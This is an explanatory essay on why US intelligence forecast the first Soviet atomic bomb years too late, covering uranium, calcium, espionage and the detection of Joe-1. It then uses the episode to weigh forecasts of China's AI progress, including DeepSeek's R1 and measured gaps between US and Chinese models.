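# The 1949 Soviet atomic bomb surprise as a lesson for forecasting rivals' AI

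## How the United States estimated the date of a Soviet bomb, 1945 to August 1949

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, almost four years before the date that American intelligence thought most probable. The test, which the Americans named Joe-1, ended the American atomic monopoly, which had begun in July 1945. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now cite the episode when they argue over how fast Chinese laboratories can catch up with American ones, because there too the leading country guesses at its rival's progress from partial evidence and worries about theft. In that debate, a frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, and compute is the chips and processing power that developers use to train and run models. Training produces a large file of numbers called the model weights, and whoever has that file has the model. An open-weight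 model is one whose developer lets anyone download the weights.

### What a bomb required

A bomb of the 1945 type works by fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei. Each nucleus that splits releases neutrons that split other nuclei, and in the right material this chain reaction spreads through the whole mass almost instantly. Two materials were practical, uranium-235 and plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up less than 1 percent of natural uranium. It is chemically the same as the uranium-238 around it, so engineers have to separate the atoms by their slight difference in weight, which takes an enormous plant. Plutonium forms in a reactor when some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons, and a chemical plant then extracts it. A reactor running on natural uranium also needs a substance to slow the neutrons. According to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*,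 that meant large quantities of either heavy water or pure graphite.

A Soviet programme needed uranium ore, then either a separation plant or a reactor, and then a working design. The American plutonium bomb used implosion, in which explosives compress the metal until a chain reaction runs through it. People who knew this still disagreed about which part was hard. The historian Michael Gordin writes in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that the physicists thought the secret of the bomb was the physics, while the engineers thought it was the industry. Forecasters in 1945 had only two cases to reason from: the Americans, who had succeeded in three and a half years, and the Germans, who had failed.

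### The guesses

Most of the forecasts below come from Gordin. The British one comes from Donald Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*.

| Date | Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| September 1945 | General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme | Three years for the science and five, with a major effort, for the industrial problems; seven to ten years at a peacetime pace |
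| October 1945 | Groves | 5 to 20 years |
| October 1945 | Leo Szilard, physicist | Perhaps six years |
| November 1945 | Groves | 15 to 20 years, "more likely the latter", if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy |
| 1946 | Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | Five years, so about 1951 |
| April 1948 | J. Robert Oppenheimer, wartime director of the Los Alamos laboratory | Not "for a long time to come" |
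| May 1948 | Arthur Compton, physicist, wartime director of the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago | 1952 at the soonest, though 1970 would not surprise him |
| July 1948 | British Joint Intelligence Committee | By January 1951 |

Groves knew more than anyone else on the list and gave the longest forecast that specified a number of years. Gordin finds that people with more access to secret information tended to guess later dates and were less accurate. Part of the reason is that Groves knew an Anglo-American body, the Combined Development Trust, had gained control of 97 percent of the world's known uranium, most of it in the Belgian Congo. Outsiders did not know this, so they could not consider it an obstacle for the Soviets.

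Groves had also asked American industrialists for estimates. At a meeting on 1 June 1945, described in Vincent Houghton's *The Principal Uncertainty* (2013), the heads of the firms that had built the American plants estimated how long the Soviets would need to copy them. Walter Carpenter of DuPont, which had built the plutonium works at Hanford in 27 months with the help of 10,000 to 15,000 other companies, said at least four or five years, even if the Soviets already had the basic plans. James Rafferty of Union Carbide said ten years for a gaseous diffusion plant, which separates uranium-235 by pushing uranium gas through very fine barriers. A plutonium bomb does not need a diffusion plant. The industrialists had estimated how long it would take to copy American factories, but Groves treated their answers as evidence of how long a Soviet bomb would take. In 1948 he told readers of the *Saturday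 Evening Post* that the Soviets would have needed more than a decade even with a complete set of blueprints. In a later article in *(W)Archives*, Houghton (2014) calls this mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival will do a job the same way you did.

Gordin overstates one side of his pattern when he writes that even the low guesses ran late, since Houghton found several that did not. In June 1945 a committee of Manhattan Project scientists under James Franck estimated that the Soviets would need three or four years, which meant a bomb between mid-1948 and mid-1949. That November the chemist Irving Langmuir told the Senate it would take three years, which was too early. Franck's colleagues had worked inside the secret programme, so secrecy itself cannot explain the late estimates. Groves leaned towards late dates because of what he in particular knew about ore and factories. Many of the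 scientists who warned of an early bomb had also met Soviet physicists before the war and thought well of them. In Houghton's account, these scientists had little influence by then because they had annoyed the government by calling for international control of atomic energy.

Those who expected a quick Soviet bomb were also not right for the reasons they gave. Gordin points out that the obstacles Groves had listed, such as the uranium shortage and ruined heavy industry, did slow the Soviet programme most. But Groves did not account for Stalin's power to take factories from Eastern Europe and deprive the civilian economy of resources for the sake of the project. Physics was the only part of the work that coercion could not speed up, so the physicists' estimate was the closest.

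### The official estimate

The CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE) was responsible for the government's own estimate of the date. Its specialists were nuclear physicists and engineers, many of them from the Manhattan Project's intelligence section. Steury writes that they had hoped to follow Soviet work through published papers, but Soviet security soon made that impossible, and the United States had no agents in the Soviet Union. ORE also had to follow other events, notably the Berlin blockade and the Italian elections. It wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, none of them devoted to the Soviet bomb.

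The first official estimate of when the Soviets would have a bomb was one paragraph in ORE 3/1, a general report on Soviet weapons dated 31 October 1946. ORE thought the Soviets would probably have a bomb ready for production between 1950 and 1953, but called its projections for the coming decade "educated guesswork". In December 1947 it doubted that they would have a bomb before 1953 and thought they almost certainly could not have one before 1951, but it declined to give a probable date.

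In the *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), CIA director Roscoe Hillenkoetter told President Truman that a first Soviet bomb was "remotely possible" by mid-1950 but that the most probable date was mid-1953. The CIA admitted in the same memorandum that it could not determine the project's exact status and was still projecting from American, British and Canadian experience.

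The estimates of mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable then did not change. An interagency committee under the CIA repeated them on 1 July 1949. In a covering note, a State Department official described this as the first estimate in which reliable intelligence backed up "what were previously educated guesses". The committee had proof of a large Soviet programme to make heavy water, and it reasoned that if the Soviets used only heavy-water reactors they could not have enough plutonium before mid-1951. It had no reports, or even rumours, of reactor-grade graphite. It kept mid-1950 as the earliest date because there were signs that the Soviets had finished what was apparently a plutonium extraction plant, but the official acknowledged that they might have built it before they had anything to extract. The Soviets had in fact chosen graphite because it was faster,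 as Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of their project, had told Stalin in 1946. The CIA circulated the same dates again on 24 August 1949, five days before the test. William Burr (2009), of the National Security Archive, points out that an ORE paper of 20 September still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date, three days before Truman announced that the Soviets had already set off a bomb.

Steury concludes that the projections became more precise and less accurate. In 1946, with almost no evidence, ORE gave a range that began only a few months after the true date. Analysts spent three years narrowing that range to a single most probable date, which was nearly four years too late. Their earliest possible date was closer, about ten months late, but it was supposed to be a date the Soviets could not beat. According to the State Department's note, military planners used these estimates and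 wanted them based on the assumption that the Soviets would solve their remaining problems fairly quickly.

### The American timetable

In 1947, the Manhattan Project's intelligence section moved to the CIA's predecessor. Henry Lowenhaupt, a scientist in the section, describes its method in *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium*. The engineers who ran the section estimated the date of a Soviet bomb as they would have estimated a construction job. They worked out the minimum time for each task from how long it had taken the United States, then judged how long the work was likely to be delayed.

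In a report of 1 June 1947, analysts used the pace of the American project to estimate the earliest date of a Soviet bomb. They believed that the Soviets had at best a small pilot reactor, like the one the Americans had started in Chicago on 2 December 1942. The first American test followed about thirty-one and a half months later, on 16 July 1945. Adding that interval to June 1947 gives January 1950, the date the analysts gave as "the absolute lower limit" for a single bomb. They later came to think that the Soviet pilot reactor had started in the middle or second half of 1947, which fits an earliest possible date of mid-1950.

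In September 1945, three hundred Los Alamos scientists had warned against assuming that the Soviets would need as long as the Americans had. They argued that the Soviets now knew a bomb would work and could skip much of the experimenting. Steury makes the same objection and adds the published American reports, the German scientists and espionage. The objection is fair, but the dates support it less than one would expect. The first Soviet reactor started on 25 December 1946, as Lowenhaupt later learned. Adding thirty-one and a half months, the time the Americans took from first reactor to first test, gives early August 1949, about three weeks before Joe-1. This single match may be luck, since the advantages that Steury lists could have cancelled out the shortages that Groves expected. Still, it suggests that the earliest possible date was wrong mainly because the analysts had the wrong starting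 point. The other three years, from mid-1950 to mid-1953, allowed for expected delays, which the analysts estimated mainly from uranium supplies.

### Uranium and export controls

American geologists called ore high-grade if it was at least half uranium. The United States had a near-monopoly on such ore, and the Combined Development Trust, which Roosevelt and Churchill had set up in 1944, was meant to preserve it. The Soviets often had to use ore that was only 1 or 2 percent uranium. Analysts at the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE) thought this limited the whole Soviet programme and offset any gains from German scientists or spying. The British committee that forecast a Soviet bomb for January 1951 reasoned similarly.

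The uranium shortage did hold the Soviets back, but American analysts were wrong to treat it as a limit. Low-grade ore is slower to refine but usable, as Houghton notes, and it is common. Nobody had looked hard for uranium before the war, when its main use was as a yellow pigment, so control of 97 percent of the known supply was little guide to how much remained to be found. ORE took its reserve figures from prewar geological surveys. By 1946 the Soviets were mining deposits in the Urals of which Western analysts had no direct evidence.

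Export controls added to this confidence. From April 1946 the United States blocked sales of equipment that might help produce uranium, beginning with vacuum pumps, and in 1947 the American command in Germany stopped shipments of pumps and heat-resistant steel to the Soviet zone. By March 1948 analysts were assuming that the controls worked and that equipment shortages had left the Soviet plants running close to capacity. Steury thinks this belief probably explains why ORE's forecasts moved later, towards 1953. Lowenhaupt, who had helped to apply the controls, was later unsure whether they had slowed the programme at all, though they certainly forced Soviet-bloc industry to make a wider range of goods itself. Some goods also got past the controls. *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent*, another article by Lowenhaupt, mentions some three million dollars' worth of goods that Soviet buyers had purchased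 in the United States, apparently for the atomic programme, including the machinery for a complete plant to extract radium from uranium-ore wastes.

### Bitterfeld calcium

The analysts had evidence against their uranium figures. In December 1946 an engineer from a chemical works at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, told the Americans in Berlin that the plant had begun making 500 kilograms of metallic calcium a day for the Soviet Union. Calcium strips the oxygen or fluorine from uranium compounds and leaves uranium metal, which reactors of that period used as fuel. By mid-January 1947 the Americans knew that the Soviets wanted 30 tons of distilled calcium a month. Distilling removes traces of elements such as boron, which absorb neutrons and stop a chain reaction.

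American firms made three to five tons of calcium a year for all non-atomic purposes. The Soviet order was for 30 tons a month, or 360 a year, some 70 to 120 times as much. German industry had used about five tons a month for radio tubes, but at a much lower purity. Steury treats the 30 tons as what the plant was already shipping, but Lowenhaupt, who worked on the case, gives it as the Soviet requirement, which is the safer reading. By his figures, that much calcium was enough to make 60 tons of uranium metal a month.

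The analysts inferred from the calcium that the Soviets meant to build two plutonium reactors with a total power of 500 megawatts. They credited the Soviets with 514 tons of uranium oxide in hand and 2,200 tons of uranium in reserve. At 60 tons of metal a month, the oxide would have lasted about seven months, and the oxide and reserves together less than four years. No sensible planner would build such an industry on so little uranium, so either the Soviets had blundered or the reserve figure was too low. In their June 1947 report, the analysts kept the reserve figure and wrote that the estimated reserves could not support a project of this size, and that the programme was "not proceeding well".

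That summer, a source inside the plant supplied papers for three rail cars of calcium sent on 26 July 1947 to Elektrostal, near Moscow, where German specialists were making uranium metal. An American laboratory found samples of the calcium pure enough for atomic use. In July 1948 the CIA raised its estimate of Soviet uranium reserves, but did not change either of its dates for the first bomb. It also raised the largest stockpile it thought possible in 1955, to 20 bombs if the first came in 1953 and 50 if it came in 1950. In mid-1949 the calcium and ore figures still disagreed. Enough distilled calcium had been made to produce 1,500 tons of uranium metal, while the ore estimate put the probable amount at 850 tons and the possible amount at 1,320.

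Lowenhaupt writes that analysts used the calcium data in the estimates of 1948 and 1949 and concluded from it that the Soviets were pursuing a plutonium bomb. If he is right, Burr goes too far in writing that ORE failed to consider the calcium reports. But the analysts would not revise their geological assessment to reflect the calcium data. Lowenhaupt calls this hubris. Steury suggests a milder explanation, that men trained in the hard sciences trusted a survey more than an informant.

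A better uranium figure might not have given the analysts the right date, because the date of the first bomb depended more on when the reactors started than on the quantity of uranium, which mostly decides how many bombs a country can make. Bitterfeld had offered a smaller clue about the reactors. In February 1947 the Soviets sent the plant new and more realistic purity requirements, which they could set because their first reactor had been running since Christmas. The analysts noticed the change but attributed it to measurements on a small mock-up of a reactor. Lowenhaupt reckoned that this left their chronology six months behind.

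### What "having the bomb" meant

Gordin's main lesson is that forecasters need to specify what they are predicting. A forecast that the Soviets would "have the bomb" in five years might refer to the basic knowledge, a working reactor, a supply of plutonium, a first test, a sizable stockpile or the means to hit an American city. Years could separate these, and most forecasters did not say which they meant. Groves attached different conditions to each of his three ranges, so a change of mind does not fully explain why they differ. The official papers also changed what they were dating. In 1946 ORE dated a bomb "to the stage of production", with a stockpile to follow by 1956, and in 1948 the CIA dated the completion of a first bomb. Gordin expects this problem to be worse in forecasts of artificial general intelligence, because nobody yet knows what characteristics it will have.

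Vagueness also made the forecasters seem to agree. Many of them predicted a Soviet bomb in about five years, and each could take comfort from the others, though their reasons differed and sometimes conflicted. Both of the CIA's dates fit this pattern, since 1950 was five years after the first American bombs and 1953 was five years after the estimate. Gordin writes that people who had said five years in 1945 said it again in 1947 and 1949, moving the expected date of the Soviet bomb from 1950 to 1954.

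## The August 1949 test and the part played by espionage

### Alert 112

The first evidence of the Soviet bomb came from a weather plane. In 1947 the Army's chief of staff, Dwight Eisenhower, had given the air force the job of detecting foreign atomic explosions. By the spring of 1949 its planes were flying regular routes over the North Pacific with filter papers mounted outside to catch radioactive dust.

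*The Detection of Joe 1* (Northrup and Rock 1966) is an insider account of the detection programme. On 3 September, a plane from Japan reached Alaska with a filter paper that had been exposed for three hours at 18,000 feet. It gave 85 counts a minute on a Geiger counter, above the alert threshold of 50. The threshold had been 100 until 1 August, so that reading would not have triggered an alert before then, but a second paper from the same plane soon gave 153, enough to exceed even the old threshold. This was the system's 112th alert, and the first 111 had all had natural causes. The Washington centre still had a chart from Friday's intelligence briefing that put the first Soviet test in 1951 at the earliest and most probably in 1953.

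By 16 September the Air Force had flown 92 special missions and collected more than 500 radioactive samples. Chemists at Los Alamos and at Tracerlab, a contractor, determined that the debris came from a plutonium bomb that had exploded in the last days of August. They could date it because fission leaves a mixture of radioactive products that decay at different, known rates, so their proportions show how old the mixture is. While this work was under way in mid-September, the Defense Department's research board ordered a stop to new spending on the detection net, which it had long thought too expensive. The Air Force had to persuade the board's chairman to revoke the order.

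CIA director Hillenkoetter's *Report of Surveillance* (1949), dated 9 September, listed an atomic explosion in Asia first among four possible causes of the radioactivity. The others were volcanoes, gases from the American plant at Hanford, and waste or an accident at a Soviet plant. Very few people saw this report, which probably explains why his own analysts at ORE repeated the mid-1953 date on 20 September. That same day a panel under Vannevar Bush, who had run American military research during the war, reported to the Air Force that the evidence pointed to a bomb. Some officials wanted a few more days for analysis, but the White House heard that a rumour was about to reach the press, and Truman announced the Soviet explosion on 23 September.

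### The size of the error

The CIA's most probable date, mid-1953, was about 46 months after Joe-1. Its earliest possible date, mid-1950, was about ten months after the test, so the test fell outside the CIA's range. The error looks worse relative to the length of time the analysts were trying to forecast. In July 1948 their most probable date was 60 months away, but the Soviets tested a bomb 14 months later. In July 1949 that date was still 48 months away, and the test came two months later.

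Hillenkoetter defended the record on 17 October before Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. He argued that it had been an "error of a few months" and said, "I don't think we were taken by surprise". The error was that small only if counted from mid-1950, a date he himself had called only "remotely possible". Senator Brien McMahon, the committee's chairman, read out the estimate that named mid-1953, according to Burr. Senator Eugene Millikin called it a "very bad mis-estimate". Representative Chet Holifield sided with Hillenkoetter and said that nobody could order intelligence out of Russia like groceries. Senator Edwin Johnson asked the most useful question: why would the Soviets have stumbled on the best method without some help? Hillenkoetter replied that Soviet scientists were very good. Two years later, the committee's *Security and Intelligence* (1951) still counted the forecast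 as a "notable defeat".

Criticism inside the CIA was harsher. On 29 September Willard Machle, the assistant director for scientific intelligence, complained to Hillenkoetter of an "almost total failure of conventional intelligence". He blamed estimates of Soviet uranium that rested "entirely on geologic reasoning". Steury reads this as a criticism of the analysts rather than the collectors, since the CIA held reports that contradicted the geological figures but had not put those reports together.

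Machle's explanation fits most of the 46-month error. Analysts had allowed three years for delays, mostly because of uranium, and that allowance makes up 36 of the months. The other ten came from misdating the first Soviet reactor.

### What the analysts left out

The largest omission was the effort Stalin could command. David Holloway, the Stanford historian who wrote the standard history of the Soviet project, *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), gives official figures for 1951 in *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), by the Atomic Heritage Foundation. They show that more than 600,000 people worked on the project. About 200,000 were mining uranium in Eastern Europe, and over 100,000 were prospecting and mining in the Soviet Union. Another 200,000 or more worked in construction, and about 100,000 in the laboratories and plants. The country had just lost 26 or 27 million people in the war. American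 analysts who projected long delays from Soviet shortages were, in effect, assuming that the government would hold back because of the burden on the country.

Much of that labour went into solving the ore problem. In August 1945 the Soviets did not know where their uranium would come from, so Groves's confidence was reasonable at the time. In 1946 they found large deposits in the Erzgebirge mountains, in the Soviet zone of Germany, and Eastern Europe supplied most of the uranium for the early project. They had also been lucky in May 1945, when Soviet physicists searching Germany found a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in the town of Neustadt. Kurchatov estimated that this saved a year on the first experimental reactor. If a delay to that reactor would have delayed the rest of the programme equally, the oxide saved as much time as the lower estimates of what espionage saved.

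About 200 German specialists also went to work in the Soviet Union, where they helped with uranium metal and isotope separation. One of them, Nikolaus Riehl, was a key figure at the plant that made uranium metal for the reactors, and the Soviets gave him their highest honour after the test. American analysts knew where many of these Germans were, partly from intercepted letters home, but discounted their help. Steury thinks the analysts should have rated the Germans more highly, because Werner Heisenberg's wartime team had been on the verge of building a bomb. Holloway's account does not support the claim that Heisenberg's team was so close. The whole German project had perhaps a thousand people, and when Heisenberg heard about Hiroshima he was unclear how much material a bomb would need.

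The United States itself revealed a good deal about its bomb project. Within days of Hiroshima, it published the Smyth Report, an official history of the Manhattan Project by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. Groves permitted this because he thought only the advanced technical details were worth hiding, and that one authorised account would prevent many leaks. His critics thought even a general outline would save a rival time. According to Gordin's book *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), quoted in the essay *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, the Soviets used the report as a guide to isotope separation, a checklist of problems to solve and a textbook for thousands of new engineers. Gordin judges that the critics were "more right than wrong".

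The most valuable information the Soviet Union received was probably that the bomb worked, which seems to have mattered more than years of secret reports. In October 1941 a Soviet agent passed on a British committee's finding that 25 pounds of enriched uranium would make a bomb. Moscow did nothing with it; the German army was approaching the city, and Lavrentii Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. In May 1945, with detailed reports from Los Alamos already coming in, Beria and Kurchatov still asked for only 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin turned the project into a crash programme.

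### What the spies passed on

Klaus Fuchs was a German physicist and communist who had fled to Britain and came to America with the British atomic mission. In 1944 he worked in New York on the gaseous diffusion method of separating uranium-235, and from August 1944 to June 1946 he was at Los Alamos. According to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a review of Holloway's book, Fuchs gave the Soviets key information on implosion and a sketch of the American bomb showing its components and important dimensions.

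He also told them that plutonium from a reactor contains atoms that split on their own and release stray neutrons, which they could not have measured because they had no samples. The simplest bomb, the gun type, fires one piece of material into another. With plutonium, the stray neutrons would start the chain reaction before the pieces had fully come together, and the bomb would blow itself apart with little force. Implosion brings the material together fast enough to avoid this. It also saves material by compressing it, because the amount needed for a chain reaction falls with the square of the density, so doubling the density cuts that amount to a quarter.

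Ted Hall, the youngest physicist on the Manhattan Project, approached the Soviets in 1944, when he was 19, and said he did not want them to face blackmail at a peace conference. He gave them methods of uranium separation and a second account of the implosion design. David Greenglass, an army machinist at Los Alamos, added sketches of the moulds for the explosive charges. In total, spies passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material from the project.

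The second account mattered because the Soviets did not trust the first. A single source might have been an American plant, and the scientists in charge had reason to think they would be shot if the first test failed. Fuchs and Hall spied independently, so if their descriptions matched, deception was much less likely. Yulii Khariton, who ran the Soviet weapons laboratory, told Holloway that he and Kurchatov copied the American design because they were under pressure to work quickly.

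The plutonium design also suited a country short of good ore. Following Gordin, *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that poor ore was adequate for making plutonium, while separating enough uranium-235 for a gun-type bomb would have been slower and more expensive. By stealing the plutonium design, the spies therefore weakened the Western attempt to stop a Soviet bomb by buying up the world's rich ore. Holloway noted in his interview, however, that the Soviets pursued both materials at once, and that their first bomb would have been a uranium gun if their enrichment plants had succeeded first. They had no highly enriched uranium until 1951, so Fuchs's knowledge of gaseous diffusion, however useful later, did not help produce any of the material in Joe-1.

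American and British investigators identified Fuchs in the month of the test, according to an August 1950 memorandum by the Armed Forces Security Agency (AFSA), the American codebreaking service. The British arrested and convicted him early in 1950. Yet Steury found that a CIA estimate of 10 July 1950 still held that the Soviets had gained nothing from penetrating the Manhattan Project. Secrecy might have excused that view before his arrest, but hardly afterwards. The codebreakers were also too confident, writing that the FBI had identified and arrested all the major figures in the spy ring when Hall was still free. Hall never faced trial, because he refused to confess and the government would not reveal in court that it could read Soviet messages.

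### How much time espionage saved

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (April 1951) estimated that espionage had advanced the Soviet programme by 18 months or more. This estimate is a weak guide to the date of Joe-1. The committee's staff supported it by imagining how far ahead the American project would be if it had known early in the war what the Soviets knew by the end of 1945, which again measures the Soviets by American experience. They credited the gain to four men, who did not include Hall. One of the four was Bruno Pontecorvo, a physicist who had fled east in 1950 and who, the staff admitted, might have passed on nothing before then.

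Most later writers rely on Holloway, whose wording is more cautious than some of theirs. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* quotes his book as saying that "the best estimates suggest" the Soviet Union could have built a bomb "by 1951 or 1952" without intelligence about the American one. He does not present the dates as his own calculation, and the essay calls them a subjective guess that deserves some deference. Burr, citing a different passage of the same book, writes that spying saved "a year or two", which is consistent with 1951 but hard to reconcile with 1952. In 2018 Holloway gave no figure and said only that he thought the Soviets would have gone more slowly.

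Gordin doubts that the spies saved the Soviets any time. The Soviets checked and rechecked the stolen data and adapted it to their own needs, and in *Red Cloud at Dawn* he leaves open whether this was quicker than working things out afresh. He grants that it "surely saved much uncertainty". *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* objects that checking a design is normally easier than inventing one. Kurchatov likewise wrote that the intelligence let his project bypass "many very labor-intensive phases". But he could not tell his colleagues where his ideas came from, so he suggested promising lines of research at meetings and they did the research themselves.

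The Soviet timeline gives Gordin some support. A stolen design brings the first test forward only if the design would otherwise have been ready later than the plutonium. The Soviets had the American design from 1945, and Kurchatov's original target was 1947, but they did not test until August 1949, partly because problems with plutonium production forced them to shut down their first production reactor. For some of those four years, then, even a finished design would have had to wait for plutonium. This makes the higher estimates of the time saved by espionage harder to accept, though espionage may still have saved some time. Without Fuchs and Hall, the Soviets might have needed even longer to make implosion work than to produce the plutonium, or might have spent time on a plutonium gun.

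The table compares each judgment with the 46 months between Joe-1 and the most probable date. It places Holloway's 1951 and 1952 at mid-year.

| Judgment | Soviet bomb without spies | Months saved | Share of the 46-month error | Months left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gordin, at his most sceptical | August 1949 | 0 | None | 46 |
| Burr, "a year or two" | August 1950 to August 1951 | 12 to 24 | 26 to 52 percent | 34 to 22 |
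| Joint Committee, minimum | February 1951 | 18 | 39 percent | 28 |
| Holloway, 1951 | Mid-1951 | 22 | 48 percent | 24 |
| Holloway, 1952 | Mid-1952 | 34 | 74 percent | 12 |

By any of these estimates, espionage explains only part of the CIA's error. Even if the Soviets had needed until the end of 1952 without it, they would have beaten the CIA's most probable date, mid-1953, by six months. But every estimate of the time saved except Gordin's is longer than the ten months by which they beat the earliest possible date, mid-1950. By those longer estimates, a Soviet bomb built without espionage would have arrived within the CIA's range. Espionage can therefore explain why the test came earlier than the CIA had thought possible, but not why analysts thought 1953 the most likely year.

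The misdated Soviet reactor would also account for those ten months by itself. The two explanations overlap, and nobody can now separate them. The table also favors the analysts because none of the months that spying saved count against them, though they could have allowed for some spying. A defector in Ottawa had exposed Allan Nunn May, a British physicist who gave the Soviets samples of uranium-235, and the British arrested him in 1946, more than three years before Joe-1.

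### Consequences

The end of the atomic monopoly helped prompt NSC 68, an April 1950 report by American officials that called for a massive increase in military spending. It also made Stalin bolder. In 1948 he had refused to back a North Korean invasion of the South because he feared American intervention. He approved it in 1950, partly, according to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, because he thought the Soviet bomb would deter the Americans. If the essay is right about his reasons, delaying the Soviet bomb by even a year or two might have postponed or prevented the Korean War.

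## The 1949 comparison in forecasts of China's AI progress, 2023 to 2026

### Who cites 1949, and for what

Some writers on AI cite 1949 because forecasts had put the Soviet bomb years too late, which is a reason to distrust predictions about a rival. Others cite it because the atomic monopoly had lasted only four years, which is a reason to doubt that a lead will last, whatever anyone predicted.

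In 2023, Gordin applied the 1940s forecasts of the Soviet bomb to artificial general intelligence, not to China. He thinks the forecasters of the 1940s had an easier job because they had one adversary to watch and already knew every detail of the technology, while AI forecasters have to follow many companies that keep commercial secrets.

Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026) also use the forecasts of the Soviet bomb in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, a white paper for the Hoover Institution. They write that the Soviet test came "at least five years earlier" than intelligence had anticipated. That overstates the gap, because the memorandum they cite, Hillenkoetter's of July 1948, gave a most probable date less than four years after the test. They class the test as a surprise about timing and offer code-breaking quantum computers and fusion power as possible future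 examples. Elsewhere in the paper, they group Chinese AI with Sputnik as a case of a rival doing what observers thought it could not do. So even they do not argue that Chinese AI advances will come earlier than forecast because the Soviet bomb did.

Two essays from 2025 discuss the four-year American monopoly on the atomic bomb. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, published in March, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt recall that the monopoly gave way to mutual deterrence. They expect a similar standoff over superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything, in which each side holds back because the other could sabotage its data centres. In AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*, published in April, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman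 use the monopoly to argue that the United States should not race to build superintelligence. They write that the bomb brought great influence, but that the arms race that followed led to the Cuban missile crisis, when Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and even.

Both essays argue that trying to secure a lasting monopoly would provoke the rival. Hendrycks and Schmidt would manage this with threats and controls on chips, while Katzke and Futerman would use an agreement that each side could verify. Neither essay discusses forecasts of the Soviet bomb, so neither offers evidence from 1949 on how well anyone can predict China's progress. Hendrycks and Schmidt also write that the Soviets "achieved parity" after four years, although they had tested only one bomb by then.

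### The DeepSeek surprise

The nearest AI parallel to Joe-1 is R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek claimed that R1 beat OpenAI's o1 on several tests and cost far less to develop than American frontier models. According to *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, DeepSeek's app became the most downloaded in more than 120 countries within days.

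Accounts differ on who was surprised by R1. The Cipher Brief article lists senior officials of the Biden and Trump administrations and many leading American developers. Langan Riekhof and Lin agree about the policymakers but write that R1 did not shock most AI researchers. Neither account is based on a survey. Both could be right, since people who had read DeepSeek's papers might still not have expected the price.

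There were public signs of DeepSeek's rise before it released R1. In 2023 Chinese media ran glowing profiles of the company, describing its ambition to build general intelligence and its new office of 1,950 square metres. Hangzhou, where DeepSeek is based, was offering AI developers up to 250 million yuan a year (about $34 million) towards computing costs. The research firm SemiAnalysis had written about DeepSeek's capabilities several times, and some Pentagon staff reportedly used its chatbot in the autumn of 2024. These signs differed greatly in value. A large office and a city subsidy would also have described many companies that never built anything like R1, and the Cipher Brief article, by its own account, has the benefit of hindsight. The technical reporting was better evidence because it was about the models.

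The Cipher Brief article concludes that American intelligence agencies should collect more on foreign technology, publish yearly assessments of it and talk more freely to companies. According to the article, analysts must now clear bureaucratic hurdles before they contact American firms. Langan Riekhof and Lin blame both a lack of contact between officials and researchers and a failure of imagination. Export controls had cut DeepSeek off from the best chips, so its engineers wrote software that got more out of the chips they had. Outside observers had assumed that progress required better hardware.

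That assumption resembles the mirror-imaging in Groves's forecasts. But neither article gives a dated forecast that R1 beat, so the size of the error can't be compared with the CIA's, which missed Joe-1 by 46 months.

### Measured gaps between released models

A capability gap is the time between a leader reaching a level of performance and a rival reaching it. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measures it by treating AI models as students and test tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ. The model solves the task with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it.

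CAISI (2026) fitted this formula to 35 models on 16 benchmarks and found that GPT-5 was the American model closest in ability to DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it had tested in April 2026. OpenAI had released GPT-5 about eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own test results suggested a gap of only about two months.

The difference comes from the choice of tests. V4 scored 97 percent on one set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 100 percent for GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison. V4 scored 46 percent to GPT-5.5's 79 on abstract puzzles that the organisers keep mostly private, and 44 percent to 78 on an unpublished CAISI programming test. GPT-5.5 also scored 460 points higher on CAISI's overall scale. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about twelve times as good. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks,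 similarly puts open-weight models 8 to 10 months behind closed ones on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones.

Other measurements fall in the same range. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. It puts the gap between open-weight and closed models since January 2026 at four months. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which found that recent open models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

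Press reports often give percentages, which are harder to interpret. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of 6 percent for June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3 percent. A percentage gap can shrink simply because the best models all score close to full marks. V4 was three points behind on the mathematics problems but 33 behind on the puzzles.

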